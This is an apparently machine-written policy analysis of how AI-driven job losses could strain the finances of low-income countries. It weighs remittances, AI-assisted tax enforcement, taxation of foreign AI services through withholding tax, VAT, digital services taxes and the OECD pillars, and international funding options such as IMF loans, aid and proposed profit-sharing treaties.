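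Filipinos abroad sent home about as much in 2024 as the Philippines' call centers earned. Money from migrants is an even more important source of support for many low-income countries, and unlike most government benefits, it reaches households in the informal economy. Remittances to low-income countries have grown steadily, though the IMF expects tighter immigration policies to reduce them.

The effect of AI on remittances depends on what work migrants do. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside office work rise by a third, so a builder in Texas or a cleaner in Madrid might send more money home. An Indian software developer in California could lose both a job and a visa. Remittances might rise while AI replaced mainly office work, then fall if robots later took over physical work. They would also fall if rich countries with high unemployment admitted fewer migrants.

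Foreign investment looks less promising. Poor countries have often industrialized by offering foreign companies cheap labor, which is worth less to a company that can automate its factory at home. Investment in low-income countries was already weak before AI could have had much effect. Net inflows averaged 2.5 percent of GDP in the decade before the pandemic and 2.3 percent in 2024, according to the IMF. The number of these countries with inflows above 7 percent of GDP fell from 16 in 2011 to 7 in 2024. Much of the investment goes into energy and mining, which create few jobs.

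Some low-income countries are benefiting from the construction of AI data centers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia export copper and cobalt, which data centers and their power supplies need, and high prices have helped both economies. A government can tax a mine more easily than a foreign software company, so this income could pay for some protection. But that income depends on a few commodities and could drop suddenly if investment in data centers slowed.

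Most countries have neither the metals nor a large technology industry. Kurtenbach reports that Georgieva said in October that the boom was bypassing them, while AI's demand for energy was pushing up fuel, fertilizer and food prices. A farming country could therefore pay higher prices because of AI without gaining much from it. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports a similar split in the IMF's forecasts. AI investment was helping to keep world growth at 3.1 percent in 2026 despite an energy shock, but more countries were falling behind and becoming vulnerable to debt.

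Rich countries also gain more in longer-term estimates. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* describes an IMF simulation in which AI raises world GDP by almost 4 percent over ten years. The gain in advanced economies could be more than double the gain in low-income ones, because advanced economies have more work that AI can improve and are better prepared to adopt it. The simulation assumes strong productivity growth but nothing close to a rapid transition, so its ranking of countries is more useful than its 4 percent estimate.

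A smaller GDP gain leaves a government less to tax. If AI raised GDP by 5 percent in the richer of the two hypothetical countries, taxing the gain at the government's average rate would raise 2 percent of the original GDP, enough to pay for most of the support. In the poorer country, a gain half as large would raise less than 0.4 percent of its original GDP.

### Reasons to expect a better outcome

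Low wages could give poorer countries more time to prepare. If software can do a clerk's job for $5,000 a year, an employer in Ohio who pays a clerk $40,000 has a strong reason to buy it, but an employer in Dhaka who pays $3,000 has none until the price falls. Unreliable electricity and paper records would slow adoption further. A government could use the delay to register informal workers and see which policies work elsewhere.

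The price of AI has been falling quickly, though, so low wages may not protect workers for long. They also don't protect call center workers in Manila, because a company in Ohio decides whether to automate that work, and it compares the price of the software with Manila's wages plus the cost of managing a team abroad. Slow adoption at home also postpones the productivity gains that could pay for protection.

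Cheap AI services could help people directly in countries that lack teachers and doctors. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, that gave secondary school students six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short program. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

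Better schools and clinics are valuable, but they do not replace a lost wage, and the evidence that AI helps people earn more is weaker. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 percent better, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

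### Using AI to collect more tax

Governments could also use AI to collect more from existing taxes. Bove reports that Moody's, using IMF data, estimates the additional revenue at up to 1.3 percent of GDP where enforcement is weak.

AI could help governments collect more revenue at customs and in tax audits. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* gives the example of a customs officer using AI to find goods with suspicious prices. If an importer declares phones at $20 each when similar shipments list them at $200, software can flag the shipment before it leaves the port. Tax officers could also use AI to gather different agencies' information about a company before an audit. An office with 50 auditors cannot inspect 100,000 companies, but it can collect more if software helps it pick the 500 most likely to have underpaid.

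In the poorer of the two hypothetical countries, the full 1.3 percent would raise revenue from 15 to 16.3 percent of GDP. That would cover a little under half the cost of full support, or all of it if the shock were less than half as large. Few other proposals would give a poor country as much money without a new tax.

The estimate is an upper limit. AI can only examine transactions that leave a record, so the tax office would still miss a market trader who deals in cash. Many informal workers also earn too little to owe income tax, so most of the money would have to come from companies and wealthier people, who can resist in court or through political connections. The tax office would need legal authority and political backing to act on what the software found.

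Recent experience suggests that low-income countries can raise more revenue without advanced AI. Their average revenue rose from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2019 to 15.4 percent in 2025, according to the IMF, partly because of a large increase in Nigeria's. Ghana, Rwanda, Tanzania and Togo have put more of their tax systems online or improved their audits. The IMF also finds that low-income countries with stronger tax administration and budgeting attract more foreign investment. This is a correlation, and well-run countries may attract investors for other reasons, but it gives governments another reason to invest in their tax offices.

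### Rich countries with little room, poorer ones with good systems

Countries in the same income group can differ widely from the group's average. Denmark's government collects 51 percent of GDP in revenue and the United States 31 percent, so full support would cost about 6 percent of government revenue in Denmark and 9 percent in the United States. Government debt is 28 percent of GDP in Denmark and 124 percent in the United States. Italy has a broad tax system and collects nearly as large a share of GDP as Denmark, but its debt is 137 percent of GDP, so lenders could limit how long it supported people.

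A country with low taxes can also protect its people if it has saved enough. Singapore's revenue was only about 17 percent of GDP in 2020, but its large reserves allowed it to raise spending from 14 to 24 percent of GDP that year, one of the largest increases among advanced economies in the IMF's figures. Low-income countries with similar revenue have no such savings.

Brazil's government collects 39 percent of GDP in revenue, a share typical of rich countries. In 2020 it showed that it could pay tens of millions of people quickly, and poverty fell that year. Its weakness is the cost of its debt, since net interest takes about a fifth of revenue.

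India has an even larger payment network but less money to send through it. Starting in April 2020, the government paid 500 rupees a month for three months into the basic bank accounts of about 200 million women. This came to about $20 per woman, or 0.15 percent of GDP in total. Rohini Pande and colleagues estimated that more than half of poor women would not receive the money because they lacked the right kind of account. India could add those women to the system fairly cheaply, but larger payments would be harder to fund because net interest already takes a quarter of government revenue.

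## Taxing AI profits and sharing support across borders

Governments with little revenue could protect more people if they could tax the foreign companies that sell AI to local employers, or if richer countries sent them money. But current tax rules give a country little right to tax a company that has customers there but no office, and poor countries are receiving less aid than they used to.

### Following one payment abroad

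Suppose a retailer in a country with no AI developers pays its customer service staff $1 million a year, and the government taxes that pay at 20 percent, collecting $200,000. The retailer then replaces the staff with an AI service from an American company. The government taxes company profits at 25 percent.

If the service costs $200,000, the retailer's profit rises by $800,000 and the government collects $200,000 more in tax, which makes up the whole loss. If the service costs $900,000, the retailer's profit rises by only $100,000, the extra tax is $25,000, and the government ends up $175,000 short. The loss depends heavily on the price of AI. Most of the saving stays with local firms, which their own government can tax, when developers compete hard, but most of it goes abroad if a few developers can charge nearly as much as the workers cost.

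The table shows what the country could collect from the $900,000 payment if the American company has no local office and keeps 40 percent of its sales as profit.

| Tax | Revenue from the payment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax on the American company, 25% | 0 | In force, but requires a physical presence |
| Withholding tax, 15% | $135,000 without a tax treaty, often 0 with one | In force in many countries |
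| Value-added tax, 16% | 0 from the retailer; $144,000 from a buyer that cannot reclaim it | In force in most countries |
| Digital services tax, 3% | $27,000 if it covers AI | In force in some countries, mostly for other services |
| Tax on a deemed digital presence, 3% of sales as in Kenya | $27,000 | In force in a few countries; treaties can block it |
| UN model article on automated digital services, 3–4% | $27,000 to $36,000 | In no treaty in force |
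| OECD plan to reallocate profits (Pillar One) | $17,000 | Stalled |

The zero in the first row follows from a principle dating from 1928. In *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, a July 2026 IMF working paper, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues explain that tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a sufficient physical presence there. An AI developer can serve every retailer in a country from data centers elsewhere.

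A withholding tax avoids this problem because the retailer deducts the tax before sending the money abroad. It is the only tax in the table that could recover most of the $175,000, but treaties often forbid it when the seller has no local presence. Many treaties allow a reduced tax on royalties, so some governments have widened their definition of royalties. Malaysia now includes payments for images or sounds sent over the internet, and a UN committee has agreed to add software payments to the definition in its model treaty. A company can still reduce the tax by selling through a subsidiary in a country with a more favorable treaty. Seven jurisdictions, including Ireland, account for 21 to 31 percent of recorded imports of digital services.

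Withholding taxes apply to sales, not profit, so an AI company with a 10 percent margin would earn $90,000 on this contract and owe $135,000 in tax. If the contract made the retailer cover the tax, the retailer would pay about $1.06 million and would be better off keeping its staff. Liu, Klemm and Lal (2025) estimate in *Shaping Services Trade* that each extra percentage point of withholding tax reduces imports of technical services by about 1 percent and royalty payments by about 4 percent. Part of that reduction could be less tax avoidance rather than a loss of real trade, and the data cannot separate the two.

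### Why the IMF paper favors VAT

Hebous and colleagues recommend relying more on VAT, which countries charge where people consume a service, regardless of where the seller is based. More than 60 countries already make foreign sellers register and pay VAT on online services they sell to consumers. They are much less favorable to digital services taxes, which apply to a large company's revenue from certain online services whether or not the company makes a profit.

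Evidence suggests that customers pay much of a digital services tax. A French assessment estimated that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large internet companies only 5 percent. Google adds a surcharge equal to the tax rate to advertising bills, 2 percent in Britain and 5 percent in Austria. Hebous and colleagues find that imports of digital services fell relative to other services after countries adopted these taxes. The taxes raise less than 0.1 percent of tax revenue in most countries that have them.

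A fully effective VAT on digital services could raise up to 7.7 percent of tax revenue in low-income countries. In a country that collects 13 percent of GDP in tax, that would be 1 percent of GDP, or about a third of the cost of full support in the illustrative shock. This is an upper limit because it assumes that sellers deliver every suitable service online. Much of the money would also come from domestic services.

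VAT is a sensible way to tax a family's chatbot subscription, but it collects nothing extra when a retailer replaces staff with an AI service, because businesses that charge VAT to their own customers can reclaim the VAT on what they buy. Banks, schools and hospitals often cannot reclaim it, so the cost falls on them or the people they serve. The paper acknowledges that VAT does not tax the foreign AI company's income. If VAT were the only tool, people in the importing country would pay to support their own displaced workers while the profit stayed abroad.

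### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, sets a minimum rate of 15 percent on the profits of corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If an AI developer in such a group books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country can collect the missing $10 million. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the money according to the staff and equipment the group has in each. A country that only buys the group's AI collects nothing, because having customers there does not entitle it to a share.

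American companies are now exempt from most of the global minimum tax. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* describes a deal, released by the OECD in January 2026, for groups based in countries with sufficiently strong tax rules. Their home country and third countries can no longer charge them top-up taxes, but the country where they book the profit still can. The United States is the only country that qualifies, according to Thomson Reuters' *What the OECD side-by-side deal means for US multinationals*. FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, objects that the criteria simply mirror existing American policy. The Alliance for Competitive Taxation's *Implementation of the G20/OECD Inclusive Framework Side-by-Side Agreement* (2026), a letter from large American companies, thanks the Treasury for protecting US sovereignty.

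The stalled Pillar One would do more for countries that import AI. It would let countries tax a quarter of a very large company's profit above a 10 percent margin, divided among them in proportion to the company's sales in each. The retailer's country could tax a quarter of the 30 points of margin above that threshold, which is 7.5 percent of $900,000, or $67,500. At a 25 percent rate, it would collect $16,875. The plan would cover fewer than 100 corporate groups and less than 2 percent of global profits.

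### Retaliation and the talks that continue

The US government has argued against digital services taxes and threatened countries that impose them. In June, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on European countries with such a tax and said existing trade deals would end, according to Euronews' *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over EU digital tax* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, reported that the threat applied to any country with such a tax on American technology firms. The Treasury secretary said Washington was pressing Brazil not to adopt one (Correio do Povo, *Bessent diz que EUA pressionam Brasil contra adoção de tributação de serviços digitais*, 2026). Several recent US trade agreements commit the other country not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies.

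A small country has little reason to defy such a threat. If it buys $1 billion of digital services a year, a 3 percent tax raises at most $30 million. If it also sells $2 billion of goods a year to the United States and a 100 percent tariff halves those sales, it loses $1 billion in exports.

The EU has more bargaining power. In November, European Council President António Costa proposed an EU-wide tax of 3 percent on large companies' turnover from online advertising, digital intermediation and user data, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). AI services are not on that list. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the tax, estimates that it would raise about €35 billion over seven years (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026). That is roughly 0.03 percent of the EU's GDP a year.

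Every member state would have to agree to the tax. Kitson (2026) reports in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* that Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta are reluctant. Ireland's prime minister says the tax would weaken Europe's competitiveness. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw "broad support" after a summit on November 26 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*), but the necessary directive is not planned to return to the agenda until 2027.

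The United States is still in the OECD talks on taxing the digital economy and, with the rest of the G7, expects a progress report by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In February 2025 it left separate UN talks on a tax convention, which are due to produce a draft protocol on cross-border services in 2027. Chowdhary, Maina and Omole (2024), in *Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross-Border Services in a Digitalized Economy*, argue that a protocol could replace today's widely varying digital taxes with one standard and raise money for developing countries. Some governments also want the convention to oblige members to renegotiate their tax treaties, as Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports. Renegotiation could matter more to the retailer's country than a new tax, because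 treaties block the withholding tax.

### The Windfall Trust's global tax

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on both OECD plans. The share of extra profit reallocated under Pillar One would gradually rise from 25 percent to as much as 50 percent, and the minimum tax on the largest and most profitable companies would rise from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. National governments would still set the rates for other companies. Because the top rate would exceed most national rates, the tax would be progressive, with the largest multinationals paying the highest rates.

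The Windfall Trust gives a "ballpark" yield of at least $400 billion a year, based on an OECD estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for the existing 15 percent minimum tax. The $400 billion is about 0.3 percent of world GDP, and less than a tenth of the combined cost of lost revenue and support if the illustrative shock happened everywhere. The yield could be much larger if the transition greatly increased AI profits.

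The two changes would help different countries. Raising the minimum tax on the American company's $360,000 profit by ten points would bring in $36,000, all of it going to countries where the company has its headquarters or operations. Doubling the reallocated share would raise revenue in the retailer's country from $17,000 to $34,000, still only a fifth of what it lost. The current division of tax is already lopsided. Google, for example, pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, which supplies less than half of its revenue, according to the Windfall Trust.

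The proposal acknowledges serious obstacles. Large companies could split into smaller ones to escape the top rate, and countries that attract profits with low taxes would lose that advantage. The American exemption is a bigger problem because the tax would miss many of the companies most likely to earn AI profits. The Windfall Trust replies that the proposal is a long-term strategy, that American policy could change within four years, and that crises make radical ideas acceptable, as COVID-19 did for direct payments to citizens.

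That reply is reasonable for a slow transition. The OECD's broader effort against corporate tax avoidance began in 2013, and the first countries applied the minimum tax in 2024. If another agreement took half as long, most of the job losses in a rapid transition would happen before it took effect.

### Loans, reserves and aid

Money from abroad could arrive before a new tax agreement is reached. For scale, the ILO estimates that low-income countries fall about $310 billion a year short of what they need to provide basic health care and minimum benefits. Replacing half the pay lost in the illustrative shock would cost the same countries about $17 billion a year.

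| Source | Status | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IMF's cheapest loans | Exists | About $3.6 billion a year in the long run | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months |
| IMF special drawing rights | Exists; last general issue in 2021 | $21 billion for low-income countries in 2021 | 17 months into the pandemic |
| Development aid | Exists, but shrinking | 4.3% of low-income countries' GDP | Months to years for new programs |
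| Global fund for social protection | Proposal | Nothing yet | – |
| UN fund for AI skills and computing | Proposal | Target of $3 billion | – |
| Treaty to share AI profits | Idea only | Nothing yet | – |

The IMF can act quickly. In 2020 it approved emergency money for more than 70 countries within about four months. *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (IMF, 2026) reports that 39 countries received financing in a recent six-month period. But countries have to repay these loans, which are meant for governments that cannot pay for their imports or foreign debts. The loans would be more suitable for the Philippines after a sudden loss of call center earnings than for a country whose workers had permanently lost their wages.

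Special drawing rights (SDRs) are a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars or other major currencies. A country that spends them pays interest but has no schedule for repaying the principal. The IMF issued $650 billion worth in August 2021, but only about 3 percent went to low-income countries, because the IMF distributes SDRs mainly according to the size of members' economies. A new issue needs 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block one.

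Aid is the largest of the existing sources. The IMF reports that it fell from an average of 5 percent of low-income countries' GDP in 2010–14 to 4.3 percent, and expects further declines. The lost 0.7 percentage points would have paid for about a quarter of full support in the illustrative shock. Donors are also replacing grants with loans. And they are replacing general budget support with project funding, which a finance ministry usually cannot use to pay laid-off workers.

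Aid could shrink again just when an AI shock increased the need for it, because donors would face the same shock at home. The pandemic gives some reason for optimism, since total aid rose slightly in 2020 even though donors were running record deficits. But an AI shock, unlike the pandemic, might not be temporary.

### Proposals to share the gains

UN human rights experts proposed a global fund for social protection in 2012. It would help poor countries pay for basic benefits such as child allowances and pensions, including during shocks. Closing the whole $310 billion gap in funding for these benefits would take about 0.4 percent of high-income countries' combined GDP. The fund could start with far less, but no group of governments has agreed to finance it. A UN program launched in 2021, the Global Accelerator on Jobs and Social Protection, helps countries plan and finance such benefits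 but does not provide permanent funding for them.

Most official plans for sharing AI's benefits concern the technology itself. The IMF calls for cooperation to help poorer countries attract investment and get AI tools and infrastructure. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion fund for AI skills, data and computing power. These measures could raise incomes over time, but they would not pay anyone who had just lost a job.

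A treaty could instead require AI-producing countries to pay a share of AI profits into a common fund, which would be more dependable than a company's voluntary windfall clause. If AI profits reached $1 trillion a year, 2 percent would cover the $17 billion that low-income countries need for the illustrative shock. The Law of the Sea convention contains a precedent. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must share part of the value of production with other members, starting at 1 percent in the sixth year and rising to 7 percent. No country has yet made such a payment, and the United States never joined the convention.

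### Whether AI-producing countries owe money

The hardest moral question is whether countries with AI developers owe more to displaced workers abroad than other rich countries do. Norway could afford to help displaced workers in Malawi as easily as the United States could, so an extra duty for the United States would need a justification other than wealth.

One possible basis for a duty to compensate is harm, since American software would have replaced the retailer's staff. But sellers of better products do not normally compensate their rivals' workers, and the retailer chose to buy the software. In ordinary trade, the importing country also gains enough from cheaper goods to compensate its own losers. This last argument works when the AI service costs $200,000 but is much weaker at $900,000, when most of the gain leaves the country. The case for a duty is therefore strongest if a few developers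 have the power to charge high prices.

Another argument for sharing the profits is that developers trained their models on writing and other work by people around the world. The Windfall Trust adds that developers relied on public investment and shared infrastructure, and should pay society back. These arguments don't necessarily support sharing with the poorest countries. Much of the training text is in English, so payments based on contribution would favor Britain and Australia over Malawi.

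The argument from need is a clearer case for supporting Malawi, but it applies to every rich country and has a poor record of securing aid. In 1970 the UN set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2024 the main donors gave 0.33 percent.

Opponents also argue that a government's first duty is to its own displaced workers. In the illustrative shock, the United States would need to borrow $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year to support them and replace lost revenue. Paying the whole $17 billion for low-income countries would add only about 1.5 percent to that, so helping workers abroad conflicts less with this duty than it seems to. A stronger objection is that the money might not reach the people who lost their pay, because many of those countries' governments have no register of them.

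### What producers could gain by paying

AI companies could gain from a single agreed tax instead of a different one in every country. Their home governments might find it easier to secure supplies of copper and cobalt and to win other countries' cooperation on AI safety. Protecting incomes abroad could also reduce unrest and sudden migration. The commercial return would be small at first, since people in low-income countries buy few AI services.

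For the United States, these gains have to outweigh a direct cost. If American companies could deduct foreign taxes from their American tax bills, the US Treasury would bear much of the expense. The Tax Foundation, which opposes digital services taxes, notes that the country is the world's largest exporter of services and so has a strong interest in resisting discriminatory taxes on them.

Under Pillar One, other countries would drop their digital services taxes in return for a share of the profits. Canada dropped its tax under pressure in trade talks and got no share. As long as the United States can get countries to drop these taxes by threatening tariffs, it has little financial reason to accept Pillar One. That could change if large markets such as the EU, India and Brazil acted together, because tariffs on all of them at once would also be costly for American consumers and exporters.
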